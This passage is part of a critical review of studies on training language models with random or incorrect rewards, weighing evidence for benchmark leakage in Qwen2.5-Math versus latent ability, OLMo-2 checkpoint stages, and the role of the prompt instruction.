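Much of MATH500 was therefore very likely in Qwen's training data. To show that leakage caused the random-reward gain, one would also need to know whether accuracy rose mainly on the questions the untrained model could complete.

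### Fresh arithmetic problems

The researchers instead generated new problems. Their program, RandomCalculation, randomly combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five operations and, separately, on 700 with ten, then tested it on 300 new problems of the same kind.

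The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact answers would almost always be zero. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the researchers used

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right).$$

If the true answer is 8586.0004, an answer of 8586 scores 0.9998 and an answer of 8600 scores 0.499. An average score of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the answers are right or that nearly all are slightly wrong.

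With this reward, scores rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The paper concludes that leakage, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH500.

The experiment supports leakage but does not rule out latent ability, because its problems were of a different type as well as new. A model can improve on competition questions by choosing its most reliable method more often, whereas a long arithmetic expression leaves little choice of method. A closer test would be to train on the original problems with random rewards and then evaluate on new competition questions. AIME 2025 comes close to this, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a small gain.

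The paper also uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much text two answers share in the same order, to compare answers from before and after training. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems, which the paper takes as a sign of recall on MATH500. But correct rewards produced nearly the same gap, with 0.56 on MATH500 and about 0.2 on arithmetic, so the gap may simply reflect differences between the two kinds of problem.

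### Looking for stored answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that it was recalling stored answers. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo-2 models, both rose. The result may not apply to random rewards, because incorrect labels carry some information about the response and random rewards carry none.

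Yan and colleagues then searched for the layers responsible. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition assumes that leakage explains every such improvement, so it also includes questions that the model learned to solve by reasoning or by formatting its answer better.

They restored the original weights of only the feed-forward parts in selected layers of the trained model. Researchers often regard these parts as a store of facts.

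| Accuracy on questions counted as leaked | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 78% | 50% |
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained model, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH500 but hardly affected questions the model had always solved. Yan and colleagues conclude that these layers trigger recall of stored answers and that later layers adapt to the result.

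Two details weaken this reading. The untrained model already solved 78% of the MATH500 questions in a group that should contain only ones it failed. The effect was even larger on Minerva Math, where the model recalled one of 272 questions in the completion test. The layers may matter for any question the model has newly learned to answer, whether or not it leaked.

The researchers also trained a detector to recognise prompts that seemed to trigger recall, then halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 on those prompts. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH500 questions, and the intervention made the model fail on 19 of the 128. Because the model had answered all 128 correctly before the intervention, any disturbance could only lower the score. A control with 50 random neurons would show how much of the loss was specific to these neurons. The detector flagged no LiveMathBench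 questions, so the intervention was never applied there, and the unchanged score does not show that it would be harmless on new questions.

The Llama and OLMo-2 models lacked the pattern in layers 18–20, but they also gained little accuracy, so we cannot tell from them whether the pattern comes from leakage or from improvement of any kind. A more useful control would be a model that improves on questions it has never seen. Even Qwen improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting or latent ability.

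### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues found large gains on questions that could not have leaked. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, kept 200 for testing, and trained OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from different points in its development. Each run made 500 updates with groups of four responses.

The model first learned from 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web pages. It then went through *mid-training* on a smaller, curated mixture that included problems in the style of grade-school mathematics, so it had seen this type of question before, though not the test questions themselves. In the table, "+5B" means 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and gains are in percentage points.

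| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random-reward run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34B tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| 3,896B tokens | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| +5B | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| +13B | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |
| +50B | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

(Correct rewards have four runs per checkpoint and random rewards eight.)

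Mao and colleagues describe three stages. An early model is *dormant* and improves with neither correct nor random rewards. A later one is *receptive* and learns only from correct rewards. In mid-training the model becomes *autodidactic*, or self-taught, and can improve even with random rewards.

The change from dormant to receptive is clear, and a checkpoint's accuracy before training does not predict it. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before training, but after training with correct rewards they averaged 5.3% and 31.1%, respectively. But with only four pairs of runs, no difference could have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

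The third stage is much less regular. The mean gain of 26.8 points at +5B came from four of the eight runs, and the mean change across the twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8. In the published scores, the average gain was 3.7 points over all 96 mid-training runs, compared with 1.3 over the 200 runs from earlier checkpoints. Of the mid-training runs, 39 ended above their starting score and 56 below it.

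The paper's own comparison of final scores shows a larger difference between the two phases, 17.3 points, but the mid-training checkpoints were already about 15 points higher before reinforcement learning. Even the full difference is not significant once the researchers correct for making twelve such comparisons ($p=0.094$).

Mid-training did widen the range of outcomes with random rewards. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 22 gained more than ten points, compared with 6 of the 200 earlier runs. About a third of the mid-training runs lost more than ten points.

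### What the best run can support

The paper's main graphs of development plot the best run at each checkpoint. This shows that a score is attainable, but the best score depends heavily on the number of runs.

At +50B, the best of the first eight runs reached 23.5%, so the checkpoint looked unresponsive. After 24 more runs with the same settings, the best score was 78.0%, while the mean had barely changed, from 13.8% to 14.0%. Three of the 32 runs gained more than ten points. At that rate, a set of eight runs would include at least one such gain about 55% of the time, so neighbouring checkpoints can look very different by chance.

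The best run can improve even when the mean falls. In a second task, the model had to combine invented facts, for instance to work out where someone's teacher lives. The +5B checkpoint started at 55.0%. Its best random-reward run reached 81.0%, but the eight runs averaged 18.2%. The mean fell at all four mid-training checkpoints tested on this task.

High scores often did not last. On the arithmetic problems, 35 of the 96 mid-training runs reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. In a separate experiment, five runs began with 50 updates on correct rewards and continued with random ones. One of these had reached 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 3.0%.

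Mao and colleagues calculate that picking the best of eight runs by accuracy can convey at most three bits of information about the correct answers. Even one bit, however, is enough to choose a very good model over a useless one.

### Two checkpoints, the same responses

In their experiment with stored responses, Mao and colleagues gave the same responses and random rewards to two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and the other from +5B. They used responses from each checkpoint in turn, with 16 runs for each of the four combinations of checkpoint and response source.

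| Source of responses | Model trained | Accuracy before and after | Mean gain | With the answer cut off at a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5%, 3.1% | +0.6 | 41.5%, 28.8% |
| End of pretraining | +5B | 13.5%, 18.0% | +4.5 | 14.5%, 38.4% |
| +5B | End of pretraining | 2.5%, 5.4% | +2.9 | 41.5%, 21.2% |
| +5B | +5B | 13.5%, 27.2% | +13.7 | 14.5%, 39.3% |

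The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses, although both models received the same number of rewarded wrong responses. Chen and colleagues' reward-misalignment account depends on that number.

These runs also had no clipping, KL penalty or weight decay. Each stored response was used once with fresh random rewards, so the expected gradient was zero at every step. One run still rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which adds to the evidence that large gains can occur without clipping.

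The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Of six planned tests, only one remained significant after correction ($p=0.044$). It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, with responses from the end of pretraining. None of the tests established that the later checkpoint improved more often or by a larger amount. A separate estimate for the +5B responses does favour the later checkpoint, by 10.7 points on average (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0).

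The last column shows how much the results depend on the scoring rule. A model sometimes answers the question, then invents another one and answers that too. The main scoring rule can then pick a number from the wrong answer. When the researchers ignored everything after a new "Question:", the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and random rewards made it much worse, so it did respond to them. The later checkpoint improved under both rules, so the extra text does not explain its gain.

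### Training on meaningless questions

If a model improves by recalling or practising particular problems, removing those problems should stop the improvement. Mao and colleagues tried this at +50B, where accuracy started at 20.5%. They trained with random rewards on five kinds of prompt and always tested on real arithmetic problems.

| Training prompts | Runs | Mean after | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
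|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same, with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions without digits | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the mathematics instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Every kind of prompt except the last kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and write the answer after a "####" marker. A few runs made large gains with this instruction even when the question was gibberish, so real problems were not necessary. Without the instruction, accuracy hardly changed.

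The study's best-supported result is that scores moved more in the random-token condition with the instruction than in the one without it. The average absolute change was 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it, and the difference remains highly significant after correction for all 290 exploratory tests. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but that difference is not significant ($p=0.125$), and the mean score with the instruction fell below the starting score.

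Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce. A simpler reason may be that the test prompts contain the same instruction. Training on it directly can improve or worsen how the model responds to it, while training on pure gibberish may mostly change how the model responds to gibberish. The adapters, the small sets of weights updated in training, changed by about the same amount in both conditions. The random tokens also differed between conditions, because only the prompts without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve". Testing the trained models with a differently worded instruction would show whether they improved at the task or whether the gains depend on the original wording.

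Other base models show a similar pattern. With the instruction, four of eight runs on Qwen2.5-7B gained more than ten points, and one rose from about 44% to 91.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, only one of eight gained that much, and three ended at 3% or less. Without the instruction, no run on either model gained more than ten points.

### A theorem about the reward

The argument with two imagined runs and two answer checkers is part of a theorem by Mao and colleagues, which also describes random rewards in terms of information. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ the correctness of the response, $X_t$ the prompt and $H_t$ the training history up to that point. If the reward is an independent coin toss, then

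$$I(R_t;C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

The theorem holds for any update rule, so it cannot identify the cause of a gain. It also does not require the average update to be zero. For example, a reward for short answers does not depend on the answer key, so it would produce the same run under either checker, but it would still push the model toward shorter answers. The theorem also takes the checkpoint and settings as given, but the researchers had chosen the learning rate using 1,224 exploratory runs, about 11% of which produced gains.

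In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set every advantage to 1, so training favours whatever the model writes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 23.0% to 64.4%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 9.4% to 22.3%. The update rule itself may have caused some of this improvement.

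However, these runs kept GRPO's division by response length, so giving every response the same positive advantage pushes the model towards shorter responses. The starting scores were also low. The Llama model rose from 18.6% to 26.8% on MATH500, but Shao and colleagues measured 36.8% for the same model without any training. The model may have improved by recovering from an unsuitable prompt or output format. The published scores are the best from each run.

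Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that such training improves performance, but the proof assumes the model that wrote the responses already favours better tokens more strongly than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the paper's formula returns the same model unchanged.

Answer formatting may also explain part of the OLMo-2 gains, but random rewards did not teach these models to follow the requested format. Under a strict rule that accepts only a number on its own line after the "####" marker, all 15 mid-training runs that had finished at 50% or more scored below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. In the runs on stored responses, the share of the later checkpoint's answers with a recognised answer marker fell from 93.5% to about half, even as more of its answers became correct.

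One model with a strict score of zero correctly answered a question about change from $84. It multiplied three items by $8 and subtracted the result to get $60. The instruction may have led the untrained model to write the marker before working out the answer. If so, removing the marker from the prompt should raise the untrained model's accuracy.
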